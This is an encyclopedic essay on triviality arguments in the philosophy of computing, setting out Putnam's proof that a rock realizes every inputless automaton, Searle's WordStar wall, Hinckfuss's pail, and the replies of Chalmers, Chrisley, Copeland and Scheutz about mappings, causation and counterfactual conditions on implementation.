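# Triviality arguments that every physical system implements every computation

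## Automata, physical systems and the mapping between them

Triviality arguments in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of computing conclude that running a computation requires so little that ordinary objects, such as a rock or a bucket of water, run every computation, or nearly every one. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle published the two best-known versions in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Both were challenging the idea that a brain has a mind because it runs the right program, which Putnam had helped to introduce in the 1960s. If the arguments succeed, anyone who holds that idea must either give it up or accept that rocks have minds. Psychologists and engineers would also convey almost nothing about a brain or a device by saying that it runs a particular algorithm.

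### Finite-state automata

Computer scientists define computations in many ways, including as Turing machines, programs in languages such as Pascal, and cellular automata. Most of the debate about triviality uses a simpler model, the finite-state automaton. This is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. The states are only labels, and the definition doesn't specify what they are made of or how long a step takes.

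An inputless automaton receives nothing from outside, so each of its states has exactly one successor. Take one with four states, and call it M:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C |
| C | A |
| D | B |

If M starts in A, it goes through A, B, C, A, B, C and so on for ever. The sequence of states on one run is called a trace. If M starts in D, it goes to B and joins the same cycle. No line of the table leads to D, so M never returns there, and a run from A never visits it, although the transition from D to B is as much a part of M as the other three. Changing the last line so that D leads to C gives a different automaton with the same trace from A. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, emphasised this difference between a machine and one of its traces.

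Automata with inputs and outputs need a larger table. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) writes each line as (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that in state S, on receiving input I, the machine moves to state S′ and produces output O′. For example, a lamp with a push-button has two states, off and on. A press in the off state moves it to the on state and produces light, and a press in the on state moves it back to off and produces darkness. Without a press, its state and output stay the same.

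### Implementation and the simple mapping account

Implementation, which Putnam called realization, is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system runs. A laptop plainly implements its word processor, but it is much harder to say what makes this true, and the mathematical theory of computation does not help, because it deals only with abstract computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation and distinguishes it from the question of whether a program can model a physical system. Scientists can write a program that models a river, but it does not follow that the river computes anything. The problem of implementation is still open. Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, asks what sets a smartphone,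 a laptop and a brain apart from a bucket of water, a rock and a solar system, and remarks that the obvious answer, that only the first three compute, is harder to justify than one might expect.

One early answer goes back to papers that Putnam published in 1960 and 1967. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. In the form that Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, gives it, with the wording adapted to automata, a physical system P implements an automaton if and only if:

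1. the microphysical states of P can be sorted into types, and there is a function f from those types to the states of the automaton; and
2. each time P occupies a type p, it passes next into a type q such that f(q) is the successor of f(p) in the automaton's table.

Physical states are sorted into types because an ordinary physical description distinguishes uncountably many states of a system, while an automaton such as M has four, so many physical states have to share a label. The map may also leave out much of the physical detail. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, points out that the map has to preserve the structure of the computation, but some relations among the parts of the physical object may play no role in the computation.

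The account gives a sensible result for a mechanical counter. Suppose a spring-driven pointer moves once a second, from stop 1 to stop 2, then to stop 3, then back to stop 1. If someone sets the pointer in a side slot, the mechanism pushes it out to stop 2. Let f map the three stops to A, B and C in order, and the slot to D. Each of these four positions covers a vast number of microphysical states, since the brass may be warm or cold and the pointer may sit slightly to the left or right, but f ignores these differences. Every movement of the pointer then matches a line of M's table. The device therefore implements M, and any account of implementation should have this result.

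The simple mapping account also covers cases that look much less like computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rock that lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. By the simple mapping account, it therefore implements an automaton that alternates between two states. The rock also implements M if we map T to A, T+1 to B, T+2 to C, T+3 to A again, and so on for as long as the rock keeps warming.

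No temperature of the rock corresponds to D, and the account as stated does not require one. Its second clause uses an ordinary "each time", so it applies only to states that the system actually occupies. Even if we assigned D a temperature that the rock never reaches, the clause would hold trivially, since the rock would never be in D. The clockmaker's pointer, by contrast, would go from the slot to stop 2 if someone put it there. The two also differ in how they make their actual transitions. The pointer moves to stop 2 whenever it is at stop 1, but a rock that is at temperature T in the evening cools down instead. Many philosophers conclude that implementation requires more than the simple mapping account does.

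### Why the account attracted people

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, still defends the mapping account despite the rock example, citing its minimalism, neutrality and generality. The account starts from the mathematics of computation and adds no substantial assumption of its own. The only other tool it needs is the structure-preserving map, which mathematicians understood long before the debate about rocks. According to Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, accounts of measurement use the same tool, as does model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages apply to structures. Curtis-Trudel notes that the account also copes smoothly with a wide range of computational models, so automata and programs do not need separate theories of implementation.

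The mapping account is also philosophically attractive because whether a suitable mapping exists does not depend on anyone noticing it or having a use for it. Sprevak explains why this matters to cognitive science, which hopes to explain mental life without presupposing it. If a brain ran a computation only because of somebody's beliefs or interests, a computational explanation of the mind would already presuppose a mind.

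The account also allows systems made of very different materials, such as brass wheels and transistors, to implement the same computation, provided the pattern of changes is the same. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and supporters of a computational theory of mind saw it as an advantage. In Schweizer's example, a human, a Martian and a robot could all be in the same mental state because all three implement the same computation. Putnam and Searle used this flexibility as the basis for an objection. They argued that an account liberal enough to include the robot also includes systems that nobody wants to count as implementing the computation.

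Even critics of the simple account tend to keep the mapping. Chalmers says that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, and he defines this mirroring with a function f much like the one above. Unlike the simple account, he also requires each physical state to reliably cause the next. The dispute is therefore mostly about what other conditions the mapping must satisfy.

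### From computations to minds

Computational functionalism is the view that having a mind, or being in a given mental state, consists in implementing the right computation. It grew out of a broader functionalism, which identifies a state such as pain by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Shagrir describes the computational version as the view that these relations form a computational structure.

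Computational sufficiency is the thesis that anything implementing a certain computation thereby has a mind. Computational functionalism implies it, but a person can accept sufficiency while holding that the mind is something more than the computation. Chalmers, for example, holds that conscious experience accompanies the right computation by a law of nature. Neither thesis requires the computation to determine everything about a mind. What a thought is about, for instance, may depend partly on the thinker's surroundings.

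Chalmers grants that a working stomach implements some computation, but his workstation could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. If sufficiency is true, minds differ from digestion in this respect, and a workstation running the right computation would have a mind. Chalmers observes that the ambitions of artificial intelligence rest on a claim of this kind.

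The triviality argument puts sufficiency together with a claim about implementation:

1. There is a computation such that anything implementing it has a certain kind of mind.
2. Every physical system implements every computation.
3. So every physical system has that kind of mind.

The argument is valid, but few people are willing to accept its conclusion. Putnam and Searle treated it as a reason to reject the first premise, while Chalmers rejects the second. Schweizer observes that the first premise often goes unstated, although without it the argument shows only that a bucket of water implements the same formal architecture as a human brain, which is odd but does not imply that the bucket has a mind.

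The second line is a problem even for someone who has no interest in sufficiency. Cognitive scientists explain what people can do by the computations their brains carry out, and Sprevak judges such explanations central to the field, while sufficiency has faded into the background. These explanations need a contrast between the computations a system performs and those it doesn't. In an example from Curtis-Trudel, a laptop takes time proportional to the square of a list's length to sort the list because it runs selection sort and not the faster mergesort. If every physical system implements every computation, the laptop also runs mergesort and every other sorting method, and the explanation fails. Similarly, an observer should be able to predict a robot's path through a maze from its path-finding algorithm, but not if the robot runs all path-finding algorithms at once, since some of them would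 lead it elsewhere.

### Strong and weak claims

Everything in the last two paragraphs depends on the word "every" before "computation". The claim that every physical system implements every computation is called unlimited pancomputationalism. It is easy to confuse with limited pancomputationalism, the far weaker claim that every physical system implements at least one computation.

The weak claim, that every physical system implements some computation, is hard to avoid on most mapping accounts, and Chalmers accepts it. Every physical system implements the automaton with a single state, and most implement the one that alternates between two states. A system that implements a complicated computation will also implement many simpler ones, and Chalmers's workstation was running the text editor Emacs and a clock program at the same time. Whether a given object is running Emacs is still a matter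 of fact, and almost no objects are.

Some philosophers dislike even the weak claim that everything computes something, because it leaves no sharp line between things that compute and things that do not. Shagrir separates that problem from the much larger one raised by the strong claim that everything computes everything. Under the weak claim, a rock and a laptop may still differ in what they compute. Only the strong claim threatens to make computational descriptions uninformative, because it implies that the two compute the same things and that a rock already runs the efficient algorithms that computer scientists work hard to find.

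Many intermediate claims are possible between these two, and writers who state the strong claim often hedge it by referring to every "sufficiently complex" system or to a large number of computations. The hedged claim can still threaten computational sufficiency, because a rock would only have to implement the one computation that suffices for a mind for the argument to conclude that the rock has a mind. Whether the rock implements that computation depends on how rich a structure the mapping has to preserve and on what the mapping is allowed to do.

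## Putnam's proof that every open system realizes every inputless automaton

Putnam did more than anyone else to establish computational functionalism, and Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, considers him largely responsible for its demise as well. In *The nature of mental states* (1967), Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. A machine table defines this state by its links to sensory inputs, motor outputs and other states. He remarked in passing that everything is, under some description, a probabilistic automaton, whose table gives probabilities for the next state. This is the weak claim that everything computes something, and he treated it as harmless.

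In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam set out to prove the strong claim that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock lying in a field. Putnam began with inputless automata and dealt separately with automata that have inputs and outputs. In the book's introduction, he explained that the difficulty for functionalism is that organisms have too many functional organizations, rather than none (quoted in Hemmo and Shenker, 2022, *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*).

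### The two physical principles

The proof uses the idea of a maximal state, which is the total physical state of a system at an instant. For a rock, this includes the position and motion of every particle and the electromagnetic and gravitational fields inside the rock's boundary. Physicists represent each possible maximal state of a system as a point in a space. The system follows a path through this space as time passes. A region of the space is a set of maximal states.

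Putnam's Principle of Noncyclical Behavior is that a system is in different maximal states at different times. He held that this is true of ordinary macroscopic open systems, though not a law of nature, because signals from natural clocks reach every such system. These clocks include the solar system and anything that contains decaying radioactive atoms. A wall may block light from a clock, but gravity still gets through because nothing can block it. Putnam described the signals as forming an "image" of the clock on the surface of the system and inside it. The hand in the image is at 11 at eleven o'clock and at 12 at twelve o'clock, so the system's total state can't be the same at both times.

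According to the Principle of Continuity, electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, except possibly at a finite or countably infinite set of points. The exceptions allow for point particles, which Putnam took to be the only sources of the fields. He treated the principle as a physical law, although it belongs to classical rather than quantum physics.

### The construction

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and take the four-state automaton M, whose table sends A to B, B to C, C to A, and D to B. Starting from A, the first seven states of M's trace are A, B, C, A, B, C, A. Putnam's method gives a mapping under which the rock goes through the same sequence:

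1. Let t1 be 12:00, t2 be 12:01, and so on up to t7, which is 12:06. Let t8 be 12:07, when the run ends.
2. For each i from 1 to 7, let the region si be the set of all maximal states that the rock occupies from ti up to, but not including, ti+1.
3. Join the regions that need the same label with "or". Let a be the state of being in s1 or s4 or s7, let b be the state of being in s2 or s5, and let c be the state of being in s3 or s6.
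4. Let the function f map a to A, b to B, and c to C.

| Time | Region | Physical state | State of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | s1 | a | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | s2 | b | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | s3 | c | C |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | s4 | a | A |
| 12:04 to 12:05 | s5 | b | B |
| 12:05 to 12:06 | s6 | c | C |
| 12:06 to 12:07 | s7 | a | A |

The rock makes six transitions, and each matches a line of M's table. Each interval excludes its end time by convention, so that the rock is not in two regions at once at 12:01, 12:02 and so on. The rock changes continuously within each minute, but f does not depend on those changes, much as it did not depend on the temperature of the brass in the spring-driven pointer. By the simple mapping account, the rock has implemented M for seven minutes.

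The Principle of Noncyclical Behavior guarantees that the regions don't overlap. If they did, f might not be a function, as Chrisley (1995) explains in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*. For example, if the rock had exactly the same maximal state at 12:00:30 and at 12:01:30, that state would belong to both a and b, and f would have to map it to both A and B. An overlap between s1 and s4 would not cause this problem, since both belong to a, but Putnam wanted a method that works for every automaton, including one that passes through seven different states in seven steps.

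The same construction works for any inputless automaton, not just M. We look up each state's successor in the automaton's table and give the next region that label. Putnam's own example alternates between two states, so he joined s1, s3, s5 and s7 into one state and s2, s4 and s6 into the other. The intervals can be any length, because the definition of an automaton doesn't specify how long a step lasts. We could cut the same seven minutes into seven million intervals to get a run of seven million steps.

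Hemmo and Shenker illustrate how one physical process can realize different computations, using a system that passes through eight physical states. If we label the states 1 and 0 alternately, the system produces 10101010. If we label the first four 1 and the last four 0, the same process produces 11110000. As they understand Putnam, nothing in the process favours one labelling, and the system carries out all the corresponding computations at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, notes that if the theorem is true, his own brain implements infinitely many functional organizations, so a believer in computational sufficiency should expect it to have every possible mind.

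### Whether state a causes state b

So far, the construction only ensures that the rock's states occur in the right order. Putnam accepted that he also had to show that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b, and he offered an argument for this.

The state a covers three separate minutes of the rock's history, so someone who knows only that the rock is in state a doesn't know which of those minutes its maximal state comes from, and can't calculate what happens next. Putnam addressed this problem with a lemma. Suppose a hybrid system had the interior the rock had at eleven o'clock and the boundary it had at twelve. The clock's image on the boundary would have its hand at 12, and the image an arbitrarily small distance inside would have its hand at 11. The fields would therefore jump in value across the whole surface, which contains uncountably many points, and the Principle of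 Continuity rules this out. So the boundary conditions at a given moment fit only one of the interiors that the rock has during the run.

Suppose that the rock is in state a at 12:03:30, and that a mathematically omniscient being knows this and the conditions on the boundary at that moment. Using the lemma, the being can work out the rock's exact maximal state. Given the boundary conditions at later times and the laws of nature, it can then calculate that the rock will be in state b from 12:04 to 12:05. Putnam concluded that being in state a determines the transition to state b.

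Chalmers objects that the being may not use the boundary conditions at later times. Putnam needed to show that the rock's state during one interval, perhaps together with the boundary conditions during that interval, determines its state during the next. The boundary conditions from 12:04 to 12:05 include everything that the surroundings do to the rock in that minute, such as sunlight, wind and any kicks. Specifying all of that in advance fixes the outcome, but Chalmers considers this no more interesting than observing that the rock's state in the next interval is fixed once we have fixed that state.

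The objection is damaging because b is a narrow state. The region s5 contains only the maximal states that the rock passed through between 12:04 and 12:05, and these form a thin line in the space of possible states. If a cloud had cooled the surface slightly at 12:04, the rock would almost certainly have left that line, and nothing in the construction would place it in b. The spring-driven pointer is much more robust, since stop 2 covers many slightly different positions, whether the brass is warm or cold. Chalmers also points out that Putnam relies on the rock's openness to its surroundings to establish that it never repeats a state, but this openness also makes the rock's transitions unreliable.

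A defender of Putnam could say that the rock counts as being in b for the whole minute if it is in b at 12:04. Chalmers replies that the same rule would have to apply to a. The rock would then count as being in a from 12:03 to 12:04 if it was in a at 12:03, and a disturbance a few seconds later could prevent it from ever reaching b. Chalmers allows that a definition of implementation might set aside extraordinary circumstances, such as someone dropping a laptop into the sea, which would also stop it from following its program. But a slightly different breeze is not extraordinary, and a laptop would keep following its program despite it.

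Putnam thinks his derivation is legitimate because he uses a weak notion of causation taken from mathematical physics. In his example, as Chrisley describes it, the boundary conditions and the laws allow a system only two histories. In one, Smith's face twitches just as he lets a stone fall on a glass, and in the other, neither happens. Someone who knows this can predict that the glass will break from the twitch just as well as from the dropped stone. The physicist's equations don't distinguish the twitch's relation to the breaking from the stone's, and Putnam was content to treat both as causal. Physicists also routinely solve such equations with the boundary conditions given for the whole period, which Chalmers forbids.

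The disagreement is therefore largely about whether this notion of causation is the right one for implementation. Chrisley thinks it isn't, because it doesn't distinguish a cause from a coincidence. He also imagines a computer screen displaying an animated Turing machine. Each picture corresponds to a state of the machine, and the pictures appear in the right order, but one picture doesn't produce the next. We would say that the screen depicts a Turing machine, not that it is one. If we could treat the signals the screen is about to receive as given, as Putnam treats the rock's later boundary conditions, we could predict every picture, and the distinction between depicting a machine and being one would disappear. In Chrisley's view, Putnam has shown at most that computation is as widespread as causation.

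### Whether a system could return to an earlier state

Chrisley also doubts the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. Putnam could have made it true by definition, by counting the time as part of a system's state, but then he would not have needed to mention clocks. He must mean that the system differs physically from one moment to the next. Chrisley argues that the clock signals could ensure this only if every system contained a counter that registered each signal and never ran out of numbers, or if the signals themselves differed according to when the clock sent them.

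He finds both unlikely to hold in general. No law of physics prevents a system from being a simple flip-flop, which receives a stream of identical ticks and switches between two states. The signals can fade, or something can block or distort them. Two different signals may have the same effect on a system, and a system halfway between two clocks may receive signals that cancel out. Chrisley suggests background radiation as an electromagnetic signal that might vary with absolute time, but can't think of a gravitational one.

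These cases show that Putnam hasn't established the principle for all systems, but they give little reason to think that a rock escapes his argument. Chrisley's flip-flop has two working positions, but a real one made of metal would also warm up and wear. Its maximal state includes the state of every particle, so it is very unlikely to repeat exactly within seven minutes. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument and notes that the result would still be strong if it held only for noncyclic systems. Shagrir observes that the result would cover a great many systems even if the principle were not true of all of them.

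Chrisley's doubts have more force against the lemma, which requires the clock images on the boundary to differ so sharply that no boundary fits an interior from another time. A difference in the rock's total state from moment to moment isn't enough. If the images from 12:00:30 and 12:03:30 were alike, the omniscient being couldn't tell which of the two moments it was dealing with, and the argument that a determines b would fail even on Putnam's own notion of causation.

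The assumption of classical physics raises a smaller worry. Putnam needs the Principle of Continuity only for the causal claim, not for the mapping. But Chrisley suspects that Putnam thinks every object has enough distinct states for any automaton because he counts continuous fields as part of the object. If physical states were discrete, a small system might run out of new states over a long enough period.

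### Time and "or" in the definitions

Some critics complain that Putnam's states vary over time. On their reading, state a is whatever state the rock is in during the first, fourth and seventh minutes, so what counts as a keeps changing. Chalmers considers this a misreading. Putnam uses the times only to pick out sets of maximal states, and the sets don't change. In the same way, we can pick out a temperature by calling it the temperature in Paris at noon yesterday. If that was 21 degrees, a room in Lima can have the same temperature next year. Likewise, the rock would be in s1 next year if it regained a maximal state it had in the first minute.

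A better objection is that we can construct the mapping only after the run is over. To know which maximal states belong to s5, we need a complete record of the rock from 12:04 to 12:05. The record ends at 12:07, and f assigns no label to whatever the rock does next. We can extend f by recording another minute, but we then choose the new label to fit M's table and have predicted nothing about the rock. Chrisley objects to this because people use computational descriptions to predict and explain what a system does, not just to describe what it did. *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998) attributes similar objections to the philosopher Jack Copeland, who argued that people construct such mappings after the fact and tie them to one stretch of time.

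Another objection is that Putnam's use of "or" makes the mapping contrived, because the maximal states in s1, s4 and s7 may have nothing in common except that he needed to label them all A. Putnam himself had scorned a similar move in 1967, when he argued that a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal probably have different brain states. Someone who identifies hunger with a brain state could reply by defining being in one brain state or the other as a single physical state, but Putnam called this ad hoc and said that nobody had to take it seriously.

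The complaint is hard to turn into a rule, however. A ban on joining states with "or" would also exclude the pointer and the laptop, because "the pointer is at stop 1" is true of vastly many different arrangements of atoms. A rule would have to permit natural groupings and forbid unnatural ones. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction can separate the two, and the distinction must be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He therefore leaves the complaint aside and bases his case on the transitions. Hemmo and Shenker argue that nothing in a system favours one way of grouping its states, even in statistical mechanics, where physicists routinely group them. In their view, a grouping is preferred only relative to an observer who is physically sensitive to it, and physics can account for that preference only if mental states are identical with physical states. Other philosophers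 have still tried to state a restriction on groupings.

### What Putnam proved

Without the causal claim, a weaker theorem remains. Suppose a physical system doesn't repeat a maximal state during some period. Then for any inputless automaton, any starting state, and any number of steps, there is a function from the system's maximal states in that period to the automaton's states under which the system goes through that many steps of the automaton's trace from that starting state.

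This is enough for the simple mapping account, which requires only that a system's actual transitions agree with the table. Anyone who holds that account has to accept that the rock implements M. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam has matched a trace of the automaton and not the automaton itself. A system that implements M and starts in A must go through A, B, C, A, B, C, A, but it doesn't follow that a system that goes through that sequence implements M.

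For example, M has the same trace from A as the automaton whose table sends D to C instead of B. Putnam's method gives the same mapping for both automata. The rock never enters a state that f maps to D, so what happens to it between 12:00 and 12:07 fits both tables equally well.

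## Hinckfuss's pail and Searle's wall

Putnam built his mapping from the order in which a rock's states occur, so the amount of activity inside the rock doesn't matter as long as no state repeats. Two other well-known arguments start from the huge amount of microscopic activity in ordinary objects. The Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised the older one in discussion at a philosophy conference in 1978. The American philosopher William Lycan, who was presenting a paper there, published Hinckfuss's argument in 1981.

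Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water in the sun. Convection currents stir the water, bacteria breed in it, and vast numbers of molecules collide. With so much activity, some of these events might by chance follow a human being's program for a short time, if we pair them in the right way with the program's inputs, outputs and states. A computational functionalist would then have to say that the water briefly had thoughts and feelings.

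This claim is more modest than Putnam's, and Lycan did not treat it as a triviality argument. How much luck the water needs depends on how freely we may pair its currents and collisions with the program's states. If we fix the pairing in advance, the water will almost never go through the right sequence, so nearly every pail would fail to run a human program at nearly every moment. A functionalist might accept the rare exceptions or deny that a lucky sequence counts. If we may choose the pairing afterwards, no luck is needed, because Putnam's method will match the water to any sequence of states we like.

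### Searle's argument

Searle (1990) made a similar claim about a wall in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He thought he had shown ten years earlier that a mind is more than a program, using the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which he follows a program for Chinese without understanding the language. But many people who agreed with that conclusion still held that the brain is a digital computer. The address was about this view, which Searle called Cognitivism. He complained that its supporters had never explained what sort of fact about a brain would make it a computer.

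His argument has five steps:

1. Textbooks define computation in terms of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and rules for changing them.
2. Nobody expects to find numerals inside a machine. An object counts as a computer if we can treat some of its physical states as 0s and 1s, with the right transitions between them.
3. We can treat the states of any object in this way, so every object is a digital computer under some description.
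4. In a large enough object, some pattern of molecular movement has the same structure as any program we choose. A big enough wall therefore runs every program, including any that the brain runs.
5. Being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass. A physical state is a symbol only because someone treats it as one, so nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is intrinsically a computer.

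Searle borrowed the second step of his argument from his opponents, who stressed how little a computer's material matters. The philosopher Ned Block had described logic gates that use 4 volts and 7 volts for the two binary digits, and others made from cats, mice and cheese. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested trained pigeons. Searle replied that carburettors can also be made of brass or steel, but nobody makes them out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer, he argued, only needs states to which we can assign symbols.

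Searle's example for the fourth step was WordStar, a popular word processor of the time. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar at that moment, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall was isomorphic to the program's formal structure, meaning that the two matched part for part. His general principle in 1990 was that for any program, there is some sufficiently complex object that runs it under some description. This doesn't support his claim about the wall, because the desktop computers that ran WordStar are enough to make the principle true of it. Searle corrected the wording in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) to say that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, there is some description under which the object runs the program.

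Searle didn't prove the stronger principle. He didn't say which movements correspond to which parts of WordStar, how long the match lasts, or what in the wall corresponds to a keystroke. Chalmers remarks that the argument is much less detailed than Putnam's. Putnam shows how to construct a mapping, and his method would work on a pebble. Searle needs a big wall because he is looking for a pattern among the molecules, and a bigger wall contains more patterns. But if we may group the movements however we like, Putnam's method matches the wall to any single run of a program, and the wall's size hardly matters. If the groups must be natural, Searle needs a reason to expect a match, and a large number of molecules is not enough.

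### Whether computation depends on an observer

The fifth step, that computation depends on an observer, doesn't rely on the claim about the wall. In 1990 Searle wrote that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, and that programmers regard such cases as a quirk of Turing's definitions. By 1992 he was saying that a system needs more than a matching pattern. It must also have a causal structure that determines what it would have done in other circumstances. He still thought this requirement would not help Cognitivism, because someone outside the system would have to interpret its states as symbols.

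Searle compared computers to chairs. An object in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one. If there had never been users or observers, the world would still have contained mountains and molecules, but no chairs, bathtubs or nice days for a picnic. The choice of chairs still isn't arbitrary, since a puddle would make a bad one. In the same way, Searle accepted that we might discover a pattern in his brain that matched the text editor vi, but he thought the brain would not be running vi unless someone interpreted the pattern that way.

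Block's voltage example illustrates how a computation might depend on an observer without every object computing everything. Suppose a gate outputs 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts stands for 1 and 4 volts for 0, the gate computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the digits, the same gate computes "or", because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Which of the two it computes seems to be up to us, but no choice of digits makes it output 1 only when its inputs differ.

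One can also accept the claim about the wall and reject the claim about observers. Under the simple mapping account, the wall runs WordStar if a suitable mapping exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But if running a program requires someone to interpret the physical system, Searle's wall was not running WordStar in 1990, because nobody was treating its molecules as symbols. The two claims are therefore hard to combine. Searle is probably best read as presenting the claim about the wall as a consequence of the textbook definition, and the dependence on observers as his own view.

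His defence of that view is rather weak. An opponent can grant that labels are conventional but insist that causes are not, since the spring moves the pointer from stop 1 to stop 2 whether or not we call its positions A, B and C. Searle considered a proposal of this kind, which leaves out symbols and describes only physical states and the transitions between them. He answered that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role we assign to it, which repeats the claim in dispute. The gate is better support for his view, because "and" and "or" are different functions. But the voltage pattern is the same under both labellings, so a philosopher who identifies the computation with that pattern can say that the gate performs one computation with two names.

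Searle had a separate objection to computational explanations, which he thought would stand even if the right causal patterns exist in the brain. He argued that finding a pattern in the brain that some program shares would not tell us how the brain produces a visual experience. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He admitted that we explain what computers do by their programs, for example when we say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running vi and not emacs. But he said that such an explanation relies on the machine's physics and its programmers' intentions, and the brain has no programmer. The intentions are probably not essential. If an identical machine had come together by accident, the key would have had the same effect, and the difference between vi and emacs would explain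 it just as well.

### Copeland's theorem

Copeland supplied the proof that Searle had left out. In a 1996 paper, which Scheutz summarises, he turned the claim about the wall into what he called Searle's theorem. It uses three notions:

- A specification is a set of axioms describing a type of machine and an algorithm for it.
- A labelling scheme picks out certain parts of an object and gives a method for finding which label each part bears at any time.
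- An object together with a labelling scheme is a model of a specification if the axioms are true of the object under those labels.

An object computes a function if, under some labelling scheme, it is a model of a specification whose algorithm takes the function's arguments as inputs and gives its values as outputs. The theorem is that, for any specification, any object with enough distinguishable parts is a model of it under some labelling scheme.

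To prove that the wall implements WordStar, we start with a computer running the program and record the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold its working data, at each step. We choose a region of the wall for each register and divide a period of time into as many intervals as there are steps. We then label each region in each interval with the contents of its register at the corresponding step. If a register held 0110 at step 5 and 0111 at step 6, we label its region 0110 in the fifth interval and 0111 in the sixth. Under this labelling, the wall goes through every state that the computer went through.

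Apart from this record, the proof needs only enough parts to carry the labels. Copeland observed that the theorem essentially restates an objection the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman pointed out that if we say only that some relation with a certain structure holds among a collection of things, we say almost nothing about them except how many there are.

Copeland accepted the theorem but denied that it shows walls compute. The axioms use a connective, ACTION-IS, to specify what the machine does when a condition holds. For example, when the instruction register contains a certain code, the action might be to add 1 to a counter. A real computer would do this whenever the code appeared. For the wall, the axiom can mean only that one label follows another during the recorded period. The theorem is therefore true only if we allow terms in the specification to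 have non-standard meanings, much as a set of axioms in logic can have models that nobody intended.

Copeland ruled out such meanings by requiring an "honest" model, which must meet two conditions. The labelling scheme must not be constructed after the fact, and the interpretation must make true the right claims about what the machine would have done in other circumstances. He held that either condition alone excludes the wall. The real computer did all the computing in the proof, and without its record nobody would know how to label the wall.

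### Scheutz's counterexample

Scheutz argues that these conditions are still too weak, because a version of Putnam's construction satisfies both. He uses finite-state automata with inputs. He labels the surface of an object with the current input and its interior with the current state.

The lamp whose push-button switches it between off and on is a simple example, if we ignore its light. The table shows how the scheme labels the same rock over the same four minutes for two different series of inputs. Each entry gives the input on the surface, then the state of the interior.

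| Minute | Inputs: press, no press, press | Inputs: no press, no press, press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | press, off | no press, off |
| 2 | no press, on | no press, off |
| 3 | press, on | press, off |
| 4 | (run over), off | (run over), on |

Every transition in both columns matches the lamp's table. Scheutz interprets the arrow in a transition as "causes" and relies on Putnam's omniscient being to show that the rock's physical state and surroundings determine what comes next.

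He maintains that this scheme is not constructed after the fact, because the rule is the same for every possible series of inputs and we can state it before the run. Whatever the third input is, the surface bears its label in the third minute. He considers the condition about other circumstances vacuously satisfied, because the labels are defined only for the inputs that the rock actually receives. He also doubts that the condition is fair, because a real PC stops working properly in a strong magnetic field.

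Neither defence is very convincing. We can state the rule in advance, but we can't apply it until someone has chosen the inputs and worked out from the lamp's table which state comes next. The computing still happens outside the rock, which was Copeland's complaint about the wall. In the first minute, the same surface means "press" in one column and "no press" in the other, so the rock isn't responding to anything. A condition about other circumstances also excludes nothing if a scheme can satisfy it by leaving them unlabelled. A definition of implementation can set aside a strong magnetic field as an extraordinary circumstance, just as it can a fall into the sea.

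Scheutz's stronger objection is to Copeland's idea of a standard meaning. Copeland never fixed the language of his specifications, and his treatment of the wall depends on what ACTION-IS means in that language. We have a fair idea of what the axioms are supposed to describe for a computer with registers, but a finite-state automaton is so abstract that almost anything with states and transitions looks like a standard example. Scheutz grants that walls may not be honest models of ordinary computers, and he doesn't take his result to vindicate Searle. He concludes that philosophers need a better theory of implementation.

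Chalmers's shorter answer to Searle is that the wall lacks the causal organization that WordStar requires. His strong conditionals require that the molecules would also have made the right transitions if the user had pressed a different key, and Searle gives no reason to think they would. By 1992 Searle could have agreed with this, because he too wanted a definition that takes account of what a system would have done. They still disagree about whether an ordinary computer's causal organization is enough for it to run WordStar. Chalmers thinks it is, while Searle thinks someone must also interpret the computer's states as symbols.

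## Counterfactual conditions and the clock-and-dial construction

The best-known reply to Putnam is that a system implements a computation only if it would also make the right transitions in circumstances that never arise. The spring-driven pointer would move to stop 2 if someone put it in its side slot, even if nobody ever does, and this is part of why the device implements M. Putnam gave no reason to think that his rock meets this condition.

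A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the natural reply to the triviality arguments is to require a robust counterfactual structure as well as a mapping. Computers are useful only because they have such a structure. A calculator that got some sums right by luck could not be relied on for others.

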